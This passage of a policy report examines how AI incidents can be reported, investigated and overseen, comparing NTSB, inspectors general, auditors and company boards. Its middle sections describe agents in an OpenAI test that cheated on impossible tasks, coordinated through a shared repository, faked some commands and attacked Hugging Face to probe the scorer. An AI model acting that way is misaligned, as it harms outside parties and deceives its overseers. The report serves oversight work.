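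Voluntary databases take a third approach. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which publishes cases that members of the public submit and editors check. Its founder began work on it in 2018 and expected companies and governments to contribute. They mostly have not. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that this is because an incident record documents harm, which a plaintiff must establish to win damages. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with some 2,000 other lawsuits awaiting the result. AI companies already face similar claims. McGregor cites Character.AI's settlement over a teenager's suicide and a growing number of product liability suits against OpenAI.

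Companies collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as bug reports and user complaints, which record some of the same failures without describing them as harm. He suggests that a company's lawyers turn its internal incident records into engineering requirements. That would help the company's own products, but other developers would learn nothing from it.

McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents and widen the scope later, because officials and companies are used to sharing information about software flaws. A security-first scope would cover the break-ins at Hugging Face and Services Australia, which any security team would recognise as incidents. It would probably miss the false police tip and the visa applications, where an AI system used an ordinary web form.

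Wei and Heim also point out that public databases often lack the information engineers need to prevent a repeat. An editor working from news stories cannot see an agent's logs. The US directory of dam incidents shows that a database can do better when federal agencies and engineers supply the material.

### A handful of companies, and few similar events

Removing names protects a pilot because thousands of other pilots could have made the same mistake. Frontier AI has so few developers that a report may still identify the company after its name is removed. A reader who knows only that the report came from one of the Forum's six members has a one-in-six chance of guessing which. If the report also mentions a swarm of agents, a hacking test and a break-in at a large model-hosting site, those details identify the company.

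Removing those details would make the report safer to send but much less useful, because other developers need to know which test was involved and who supplied it. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a summary of a paper by Noam Kolt and colleagues, still recommends anonymised reports for damaging information. Anonymity could work for common problems, such as a safeguard that several models breach in similar ways, but it would do little to protect a developer reporting a rare and spectacular incident.

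INPO's approach may work better in these cases. With 27 members, it could not rely on anonymity either. It knows which plant has which problem and protects the plant by keeping the assessment confidential. A learning body for AI could likewise receive full reports, with names and logs, and send other developers only what they need to fix. Those developers might still guess whose incident it was, but they would not receive the evidence.

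A learning body could also copy NASA more closely by taking reports from individuals. Developers and their contractors employ thousands of people, so an engineer could stay anonymous even if the company could be identified. Wei and Heim note that unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes but barely exist in the AI industry. Engineers would have to trust the new body without a union to vouch for it.

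NASA receives about 10,000 reports a month, so it can notice that pilots keep misreading the same sign. AI developers disclosed about 30 unauthorised actions between July and October 2026, which would produce no alerts at NASA's April rate of one per 190 reports. With so few reports, each AI incident needs much closer study by people who can read agent logs and reproduce the failure, and a learning body would look more like a small engineering team than a statistics office.

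If the body also took near misses, it might receive as many as 100 reports per working day. NASA handled 408 per working day in 2023, so a body with enough staff could handle 100. NASA manages this volume by quickly screening every report and fully analyzing only some.

Finally, NASA can usually find somebody with the authority to act on an alert, such as an airport or the FAA. In AI, the alert might have to go to a developer, a test contractor, or an agency that has never dealt with AI agents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing regulators could deal with some of the risks a reporting system uncovers, without new powers specific to AI. Before it finds something urgent, a learning body would need to know which regulator to call.

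### Whether AI developers share a fate

Nuclear companies accept INPO's inspections partly because an accident at one plant can hurt them all. INPO tells prospective members in *Member Services* that "the reputation of one affects the reputation of many". After Three Mile Island, even an operator with a spotless record had to worry about the worst plant in the country.

AI developers share some of that risk, mainly through politics. OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal led Australia to announce a regulator for the whole industry. When Anthropic disclosed its visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure from every developer. A much worse incident would presumably bring stricter rules even for developers that had nothing to do with it.

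AI developers, though, can gain customers when a competitor is embarrassed. A business that loses confidence in OpenAI can buy from Anthropic or Google, often within days. California sued only OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, even though OpenAI says every major laboratory has found the same problem. When INPO began, most American utilities had regional monopolies, so a plant that admitted a fault to another plant was unlikely to lose customers to it.

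By the oil spill commission's criteria, frontier AI is technically complex and needs expert staff, but its revenues depend only partly on the industry's collective safety record. Governments could strengthen that link by requiring developers to insure one another against large losses, much as Devanney says US law does for nuclear plants. Each developer would then have a financial reason to want the others inspected. Insurers would first need to estimate how likely such losses are, which is hard with so few incidents.

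### Rivalry, free riding and capture

Developers are reluctant to share details that might help a competitor. Wei and Heim note that developers have been slow to reveal information about their models and training data, some of which may be essential for learning from incidents. A neutral body can help by receiving the sensitive evidence and passing on only the lesson. It could tell other developers that a scoring system is vulnerable without revealing how OpenAI trains its agents.

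Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, is another obstacle. Companies that warn each other about a leaky test environment probably face little legal risk. If they agree to delay their next models until they have fixed it, the agreement may look like a cartel's, even when the motive is safety. The Frontier Model Forum says it designed its arrangements to comply with antitrust law. A learning body can reduce the risk by having its own staff handle the reports and by removing release dates, prices and customers' names. Lawmakers could also specify which exchanges are legal. Wei and Heim list this among the questions to settle in advance.

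Free riding would remain a problem even if every exchange were legal. Suppose a report costs its sender $5 million in legal fees and embarrassment, and saves each of five other members $2 million. The group gains $5 million overall, but the sender loses $5 million, so each member has a reason to read the others' reports without sending its own.

Kolt and colleagues propose that developers post a bond when they join and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. In the example above, a member that stood to lose a $20 million bond would do better to report whenever the chance of being caught hiding an incident was above 25%. But a body that only waits for reports would struggle to detect hidden incidents. INPO largely avoids this problem by visiting plants. A learning body for AI could ask for similar access to logs, but it would then be doing much of an independent inspector's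 job.

The members may also come to control the body. Chief executives and other senior managers from the industry sit on INPO's board, and outsiders cannot see the grades, so they would struggle to notice if the reviews became lenient. Ellis, who used to run INPO, maintains that it is independent of its board, its members and the regulator. The best safeguard is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has its own inspectors at the same plants and can shut a plant that INPO has treated too leniently. The United States has no equivalent regulator for the companies in the Frontier Model Forum.

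Government funding would make a learning body less dependent on its members but more dependent on politicians. When NASA asked for public comments on its aviation system in 2025, some pilots feared cuts, although Wiles's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes an assurance that the review was routine. A fee on developers, set by law, would reduce both problems, because companies could not withhold it after a critical report and the body would not have to request a budget every year.

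## Giving the case to an independent inspector

A developer that reports an incident decides what goes into the report. An inspector can compare the report with the logs, question the engineers, and look for causes the developer missed or left out.

Other fields use three kinds of inspector. An accident investigator finds out why a crash or failure happened and recommends changes. An inspector general works inside a government agency but reports to both the agency's head and Congress. An auditor checks a company against a stated standard, and the company usually chooses and pays the auditor.

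### Accident investigators

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and the more serious accidents in other kinds of transport. Airlines must notify it of an accident immediately and preserve the wreckage, flight recorders and records until the NTSB takes or releases them. Its investigators can enter sites, copy records and issue subpoenas. The NTSB then publishes the probable cause and its recommendations. It cannot fine anyone, suspend a licence or order a repair.

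The NTSB lets the companies involved in an accident help investigate it, because they often understand the equipment better than anyone else. Under its party system, it can invite the airline, the manufacturer and the unions to send technical staff, who collect and examine evidence under the direction of an NTSB investigator. The Federal Aviation Administration has a right to take part. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers, and they need the NTSB's permission to release information. They can submit their own conclusions, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the board's members vote on the cause.

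The obvious weakness is that companies with a lot to lose help to gather the evidence. The NTSB can, however, throw a party out. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had published details of the case. (Tesla said it had chosen to leave.)

An AI investigation would need similar help from the developer, since few outsiders know its test systems well. Under party rules, the developer's engineers would explain the logs, but the investigators would decide which questions to ask and which dates to cover.

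The law also bars the NTSB's final report, including its finding of probable cause, from being used as evidence in civil suits for damages. Plaintiffs can still use the investigators' factual reports, and NTSB staff can testify about facts but not give opinions. An engineer can therefore help the NTSB work out a cause without worrying that a jury will hear the agency's conclusion as an official verdict.

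If the Attorney General concludes that an accident was probably an intentional crime, the FBI takes the lead. This rule would be harder to apply to AI agents, because a break-in by an agent looks like a crime to the victim even if no person intended it. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A law creating an AI accident board should therefore specify who gets the logs first.

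The President appoints the NTSB's five members with the Senate's consent. They serve five-year terms, and no more than three can belong to the same political party. The law allows the President to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. When the NTSB sends its budget request to the White House, it must also send a copy to Congress, so Congress can see if the White House later asks for less. Despite these protections, President Trump dismissed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and Brown sued. A board of five can keep working after losing a member, but an office built around one inspector might not be able to.

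### Inspectors general

Congress created most federal inspectors general through a 1978 law. An inspector general can examine nearly all of an agency's records and can subpoena documents from outsiders such as contractors. With a few exceptions, mostly for national security, the agency's head cannot stop an investigation.

Twice a year, the inspector general reports to the agency's head, who must send the report to Congress within 30 days and may add comments but not change it. For an especially serious problem, the limit is seven days.

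An inspector general oversees a government agency, not the companies that the agency regulates. But recipients of AI incident reports also make mistakes, and an inspector general could check their work. Services Australia, for example, helped to review its own slow response to OpenAI's email. An inspector general could have examined that response without the agency's agreement. The reporting rule could also work inside a developer, if an inspector sent the same findings to the chief executive and to a regulator.

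The weakness of this arrangement is that the President can dismiss an inspector general for almost any reason. The President must give Congress 30 days' notice and, since 2022, detailed reasons specific to the case. But on 24 January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, with immediate effect, citing only changing priorities.

Eight of the inspectors sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were illegal, but she did not reinstate anyone, because the President could give the required notice and dismiss them again a month later. The notice rule gave Congress a chance to object, but it did not protect anyone's job. A fixed term, with removal only for misconduct or neglect, would give a court a better reason to reinstate an inspector.

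Inspectors can also be vulnerable through their funding. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld funds from the council that supports inspectors general, and the websites of many inspectors, including pages for reporting wrongdoing, went offline. The law gives inspectors general their own budget lines, but these did not protect the services they shared.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

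The Cyber Safety Review Board was an attempt to create an equivalent of the NTSB for hacking. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up the following year. Its part-time members were government officials and experts from companies such as Google. It could not subpoena evidence.

Its best-known review, published in April 2024, examined how hackers linked to China broke into the Microsoft email accounts of senior US officials. The board found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. It also criticised Microsoft for leaving an inaccurate explanation of the attack online. Microsoft had admitted the mistake to the board in November 2023 but did not correct its public account until March 2024, after repeated questions.

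This review shows what an inspector can do without a subpoena. Microsoft cooperated, the board published an embarrassing report, and the company's president told Congress that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every problem the board identified. But Microsoft had strong reasons to cooperate because it sells a lot of software to the government, and a developer with no such contracts might refuse.

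The board also had little control over its cases. Biden's order told it to start with the SolarWinds hack, an earlier intrusion into federal agencies, but it was given a different case and never reviewed SolarWinds.

In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all the members of the department's advisory committees, including this board, which was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. Because an executive order had created the board, the administration could end its work without a vote in Congress. A statute would have made that harder, but it would also need to provide money and staff, since an agency can withhold them from a board it cannot abolish.

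### The investigation at OpenAI

The closest AI precedent is a joint investigation by two METR staff and Redwood Research's chief scientist. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) are unusually open about its terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI invited them, and the two sides agreed on seven questions on 29 July. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

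OpenAI first planned two days on its premises, then invited the investigators back twice, for six days in total. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth and received two main sets of evidence:

- more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another;
- about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

The investigators substantially revised their report after each return visit, so a two-day inspection would have produced a worse account. They began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, and on the last visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a much simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators already had some of these. They checked a random sample of messages and concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of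 the relevant activity on the board.

They traced the attack to several causes. The test's creators estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found traces of other agents in a shared software repository. About 1,200 agents began exchanging messages there. They soon had the answers, but they assumed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers found in the wrong way, so around 700 of them attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about the scorer. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the answers would probably have passed.

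The seven questions left out a lot. The investigators did not examine:

- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how training had produced the behaviour, or how to fix it;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
- how far the agents had compromised computer systems;
- OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs.

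The missing question about training is especially important. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that its training may have inadvertently reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI also brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but METR and Redwood had no mandate to check the finding about training. OpenAI did request one additional question, whether the test itself had contributed. That question was fair and its answer was useful, but other developers also need to know whether the training contributed.

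OpenAI could redact anything in the report that was not already public. The investigators' private report to OpenAI included more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the published version to 30. The investigators said at the top of the published version that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. This practice is worth copying because it helps readers judge redactions they cannot see.

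The investigators also admit that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. NTSB investigators do not have this worry, because the agency does not need an airline's invitation to investigate a crash.

A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong wanted OpenAI to allow "NTSB-level access" or face a law requiring it. GovAI makes a similar but milder criticism, that the voluntary investigations identified concrete lessons but their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

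### Preserving evidence for investigators

On 4 July, days before the attack, heavy use by agents crashed OpenAI's software repository. The company investigated and switched to a fresh copy on 6 July, which erased the messages that agents had left there. Removing a compromised system was sensible, but the investigators later saw only one transcript from before the switch, which showed that an agent had found a message board on 26 June. If OpenAI had copied the messages and read them before restarting the tests on 7 July, it might have realised that the agents were cooperating.

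Some later evidence was incomplete or unreliable too. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and at least 7% contained a command or result that the agent had faked. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the messages, agents also had administrator access to systems that held them. The investigators found no sign that agents had deleted or altered messages, but could not rule it out.

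The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. Its analysis contained errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often described agents' conduct too charitably. An inspector should preferably use a model from a different developer, although this requires the first developer to let sensitive logs leave its systems.

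*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of agent incidents into three kinds and links them to the evidence an investigator needs, which helps in deciding which evidence to keep. The Hugging Face attack has a likely example of each kind of cause.

| Kind of cause | Example from the Hugging Face attack | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| System: how the developer trained and built the agent | OpenAI had trained agents to work together in some situations | Training data and methods, standing instructions, access to the model |
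| Context: the task, tools and information | Impossible tasks and a shared software repository | The exact task, tool versions, tool logs |
| Cognitive error: a mistake in the agent's reasoning or actions | The assumption that a scorer would read the transcripts | Full transcripts, including the reasoning |

The training example is still a hypothesis. To test it, an investigator could give the same model solvable tasks and see whether it still joined other agents in cheating. METR and Redwood could not do this because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the attack. Restricting access to a dangerous model is reasonable, but an inspector needs a secure way to run it.

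A preservation rule for developers could follow the NTSB's rule on wreckage. Once staff suspected an incident, they would have to stop automatic deletion and copy any shared system before cleaning it. The rule could also make the October federal guidance on evidence compulsory, since a voluntary recommendation is easy to forget in an emergency.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for weeks or months, so they may notice an incident that nobody has reported. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same pledge.

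The companies and the evaluators then argued over who would control publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October because they feared evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

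Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in a few predefined categories. METR can say publicly if it thinks a redaction was unjustified.

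Not every evaluator gets those terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic defends this requirement for new evaluators because they are still learning how its models work. But an evaluator that hopes to reach a higher tier has a reason to avoid annoying the company.

OpenAI announced its evaluators on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and each has a narrow task:

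- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed something broader.
- Six people from Apollo will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls, including during internal use.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
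- Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems.

Apollo's task is the most likely to reveal unreported incidents because it includes a search for past misconduct by models inside the company. But Apollo has limited access to staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A critic quoted there adds that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. This is a serious gap because engineers often discuss a strange log on Slack long before anyone calls it an incident. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

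Apollo also cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work essential. The right is valuable, but a reader who learns that OpenAI declined to confirm an unnamed finding still does not know what went wrong.

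OpenAI dismissed three staff in October, and two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI says they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the programme but notes that none of the four tasks includes checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. He also thinks the programme falls far short of Altman's pledge, which seems right given the limits on time, staff and messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for approving each member of many of the teams.

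Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its programme to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. The comparison is apt for daily access but not for authority, because a bank cannot choose its examiners, redact their findings or ask them to leave.

### Auditors and the laws about them

An auditor usually asks whether a company did what a standard or its own published policy requires. An audit is therefore less useful than an accident investigation for working out why an agent attacked someone. But an auditor could compare a developer's internal list of incidents with the reports it sent out, and check whether the developer made the fixes it promised.

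Auditors may be lenient with a client that pays them well. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen had approved accounts that hid Enron's debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit, and created a public board to inspect those auditors.

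The AI industry has not settled its own version of this rule. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay directly for evaluation by the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. Accenture would not meet the standard proposed in an open letter by a group of evaluators, who argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess.

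Illinois's SB 315, a frontier AI law, requires outside audits. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that Illinois and New York were already considering annual third-party audits. The voluntary White House Accord also promises outside auditors. A legal duty prevents a developer from cancelling its audits after a bad year, but it does not make the auditor independent if the developer can still replace a strict firm with a lenient one.

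Two California bills from 2025 address the quality of auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would let the state approve private organisations to certify developers. Certified developers would gain some protection against lawsuits, which would give them a good reason to take part, but the certifiers might compete for clients by being lenient. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency and that people have a way to report auditors' misconduct. A register could help a regulator find and exclude bad auditors, but only if someone notices their poor work.

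### Who appoints, pays and publishes

| Inspector | Who appoints | Who pays | Can it compel evidence? | Who receives the findings | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | President and Senate | Congress | Yes | The public and whoever can make the changes | The NTSB |
| Inspector general of a large agency | President and Senate | Congress | Yes | Agency head and Congress | The inspector general, within secrecy laws |
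| Cyber Safety Review Board | Homeland Security | Homeland Security | No | The President, through the department | Homeland Security |
| METR and Redwood, after the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | METR, with free model use from OpenAI | No | OpenAI, then the public | METR and Redwood, after OpenAI's redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Not stated | No | Anthropic and the public | METR, after narrow redactions |
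| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Not stated | No | OpenAI and the public | Apollo, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No | Not settled | Not settled |

In every AI row of the table, the developer chooses the inspector, and nobody can compel the developer to produce evidence. Refusing the developer's money, as METR does, solves only part of the problem, because METR still depends on OpenAI and Anthropic for the access that makes its work valuable.

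A legislature could fix most of this by creating a small investigation board with fixed terms, its own budget and subpoena power. It could fund the board through a fee on all frontier developers, so that no company paid its own inspector. The board could hire METR, Apollo or similar groups for particular cases. Developers would still need some say over redactions, but the board or a judge should settle disputes.

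The board would also need to choose its cases. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a loss of control. METR and Redwood spent 18 person-days on site investigating one of them. At that rate, all 80 would take 1,440 person-days, or about six and a half years of work for one person, plus $32 million in model use. Most incidents are much smaller than an attack by 700 agents, so the total would probably be far lower. Even so, a board should reserve full investigations for serious incidents and for near misses that reveal a new kind of failure.

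### Before and after an investigation

An inspector usually arrives after someone else has reported the event. The NTSB relies on airlines' duty to notify it, and METR and Redwood came to OpenAI only after Hugging Face had detected the attack. Embedded evaluators can find some incidents, but only in the records they are allowed to search. An investigation board for AI would therefore need to receive the same mandatory reports as the regulator, at the same time. Otherwise, the regulator could decide which cases the board heard about.

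An independent inspector would also need someone to enforce its recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation must answer the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days and explain any refusal, but companies can ignore the ones addressed to them. In 2017 the NTSB asked six carmakers to limit their driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for, and to monitor drivers' attention better. Five replied, but Tesla still had not by February 2020. In December 2023, after an investigation by the road safety regulator, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add stronger checks on drivers' attention.

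## Reporting to the developer's own board

A company's board can order a repair that an independent inspector can only recommend. Directors can also learn of an incident before anyone outside the company, if the employees between them and the engineers pass it on.

### How a report climbs a company

Companies differ in the details, but a report usually starts when an engineer or an automated monitor detects something strange in an agent's logs. An incident team then decides whether to stop the agent and how serious the event is. If it looks serious, the team tells an executive, such as the head of security, who talks to the lawyers and decides whether the chief executive and the directors need to know. The chair of a board committee can then call a meeting at once or leave the matter for the next scheduled one.

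The report can stop at any of these points, often for ordinary reasons. The engineer may assume the behaviour is a bug, or the incident team may fix the immediate fault and close the case. The executive may want a full explanation before telling the directors, or may be worried about a launch date. Even a report that reaches the committee may be one line in a long set of slides.

At OpenAI, warnings about the agents that later attacked Hugging Face seem not to have gone far up the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, has collected the company's disclosures about them. In May a team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were leaving one another messages, but did not understand why this mattered. On 27 June staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to the hacking test, and advised that stopping the test "was not required".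 Their advice may have been reasonable given what they knew, but the core of the attack began 11 days later. As of September, OpenAI had not said whether the board's safety committee heard about either warning.

A committee that meets every three months would probably not have met in the 11 days between the June warning and the attack. The chance of a meeting in that period is about 12%. It rises to about 63% if the period starts on 12 May, when the agents' messages began. The chair therefore needs urgent reports between meetings.

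Staff changes can also disrupt reporting to the board. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, but OpenAI says the team remains. The company's head of safety systems had announced his departure days before the attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety staff in October, two of whom had helped to investigate the attack. The three warned that their dismissals had a chilling effect on former colleagues.

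A company can make these stops less likely by writing down which events must go straight to the committee's chair. For example, it could require someone to call the chair within 24 hours if an agent reaches an outside system without permission, even if nobody can explain the event yet. The committee could also receive a list of the incidents that staff closed at lower levels and look into a few itself. At OpenAI in June, a director who saw such a list might have asked why agents in separate tests were talking to each other.

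### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, each company should set up four layers of oversight:

1. internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
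2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Those meetings matter a lot because, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the Accord neither creates a common auditor nor specifies a single way of testing. Two companies could therefore pass very different audits whose results nobody could compare.

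The fourth layer could solve part of the problem at OpenAI. Under the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the committee receives reports "from the teams operating the controls" as well as from the auditors. If companies follow this literally, a warning could reach directors without going through the chief executive.

On 3 December administration officials and the companies agreed on dates, which CNA lists:

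| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for introducing the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for the controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The order is awkward because auditors may start work a month before the minimum standards exist, and a committee that first meets in January will not have chosen an auditor that managers hired in December.

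The Accord does not require a company to notify a regulator of an incident, sets no deadline for reporting one to the board or anyone else, and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and CBS News quotes him as saying the companies understand "they have to self-police". If an agent broke into another business, the developer could repair the fault, discuss the case privately in its board committee, tell nobody outside, and still meet the Accord's terms. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law, and a legislature could then add the missing duties.

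According to ITPro, OpenAI says its four outside evaluators help it meet its commitments under the Accord. The tasks it has announced for them do not include checking whether incident reports reach the board.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced an independent board committee to oversee safety, chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer. A year later, Fortune (2025) still described a panel of four. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and has since worked on testing models for the US government.

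The committee's powers come partly from agreements that OpenAI made with two attorneys general when it restructured in October 2025. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair may not be a director of the business. It can require safety measures, including a halt to a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The business's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests. Delaware News (2025) describes the same powers and duties in that state's agreement.

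The power to halt a release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test. The committee also has an "effective approval right" over the business's safety and security actions in both development and deployment. That right might therefore extend to a dangerous test, but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines it.

The committee has used its powers. Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. He said its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that it had met no pushback. This is good evidence that the committee is more than a formality, although OpenAI has not explained which models the committee delayed or why.

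Most of the information that reaches the committee concerns releases. In 2024 OpenAI promised the committee briefings on safety tests for major models, regular technical assessments and reports on monitoring after release. Kolter can also attend the business's board meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors. But if managers don't tell those directors about an incident in an internal test, Kolter won't learn about it through them.

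A committee of part-time directors also needs staff who can look for such incidents, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has any. The committee could use the California agreement to get a few engineers with direct access to incident logs. The agreement obliges the business to supply the staff and services that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board decides if the two sides disagree.

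The nonprofit's board would make that decision, and nearly all its members also sit on the business's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Christiano, who attends the business's board only as a non-voting observer. Two directors who joined both boards in 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, also run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the business is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have had the committee in mind, but nothing in his answer indicates that the nonprofit plans to hire safety engineers soon.

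In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He thinks outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His own committee is hard to judge by that standard because the public knows little beyond two formal delays.

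### Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX

Anthropic splits oversight between its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group with no financial stake in the company. The Trust chooses some of Anthropic's directors, and its founding terms let that share grow to a majority, but it does not approve individual releases. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since rewritten, the chief executive and a designated safety officer made release decisions and shared them with the board and the Trust. The officer also had to update the board regularly on substantial breaches of the policy. An AI agent can break into another company without its developer breaching a policy on catastrophic risk, so it is unclear whether such a rule would have covered Anthropic's own incidents in 2026.

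Google makes its main decisions about dangerous capabilities below board level. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework, councils of senior staff review the company's response when a model reaches a warning threshold. The same year, Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance as part of a settlement with shareholders who had sued over its antitrust problems. Such a committee could take on agent incidents, though it arose from concerns about legal compliance.

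Meta's board has a committee for audit and risk and another for privacy. Under Meta's 2025 framework for frontier AI, company leadership approves releases. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so directors who tried to stop a model against his wishes could lose their seats. Elon Musk has similar control over SpaceX, which now owns xAI. In its 2025 risk framework, xAI planned to make "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks.

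The Accord asks each of these companies to designate a new or existing board committee. An audit committee already knows how to question auditors, but it may have nobody who can read an agent's logs.

### What the law asks of directors

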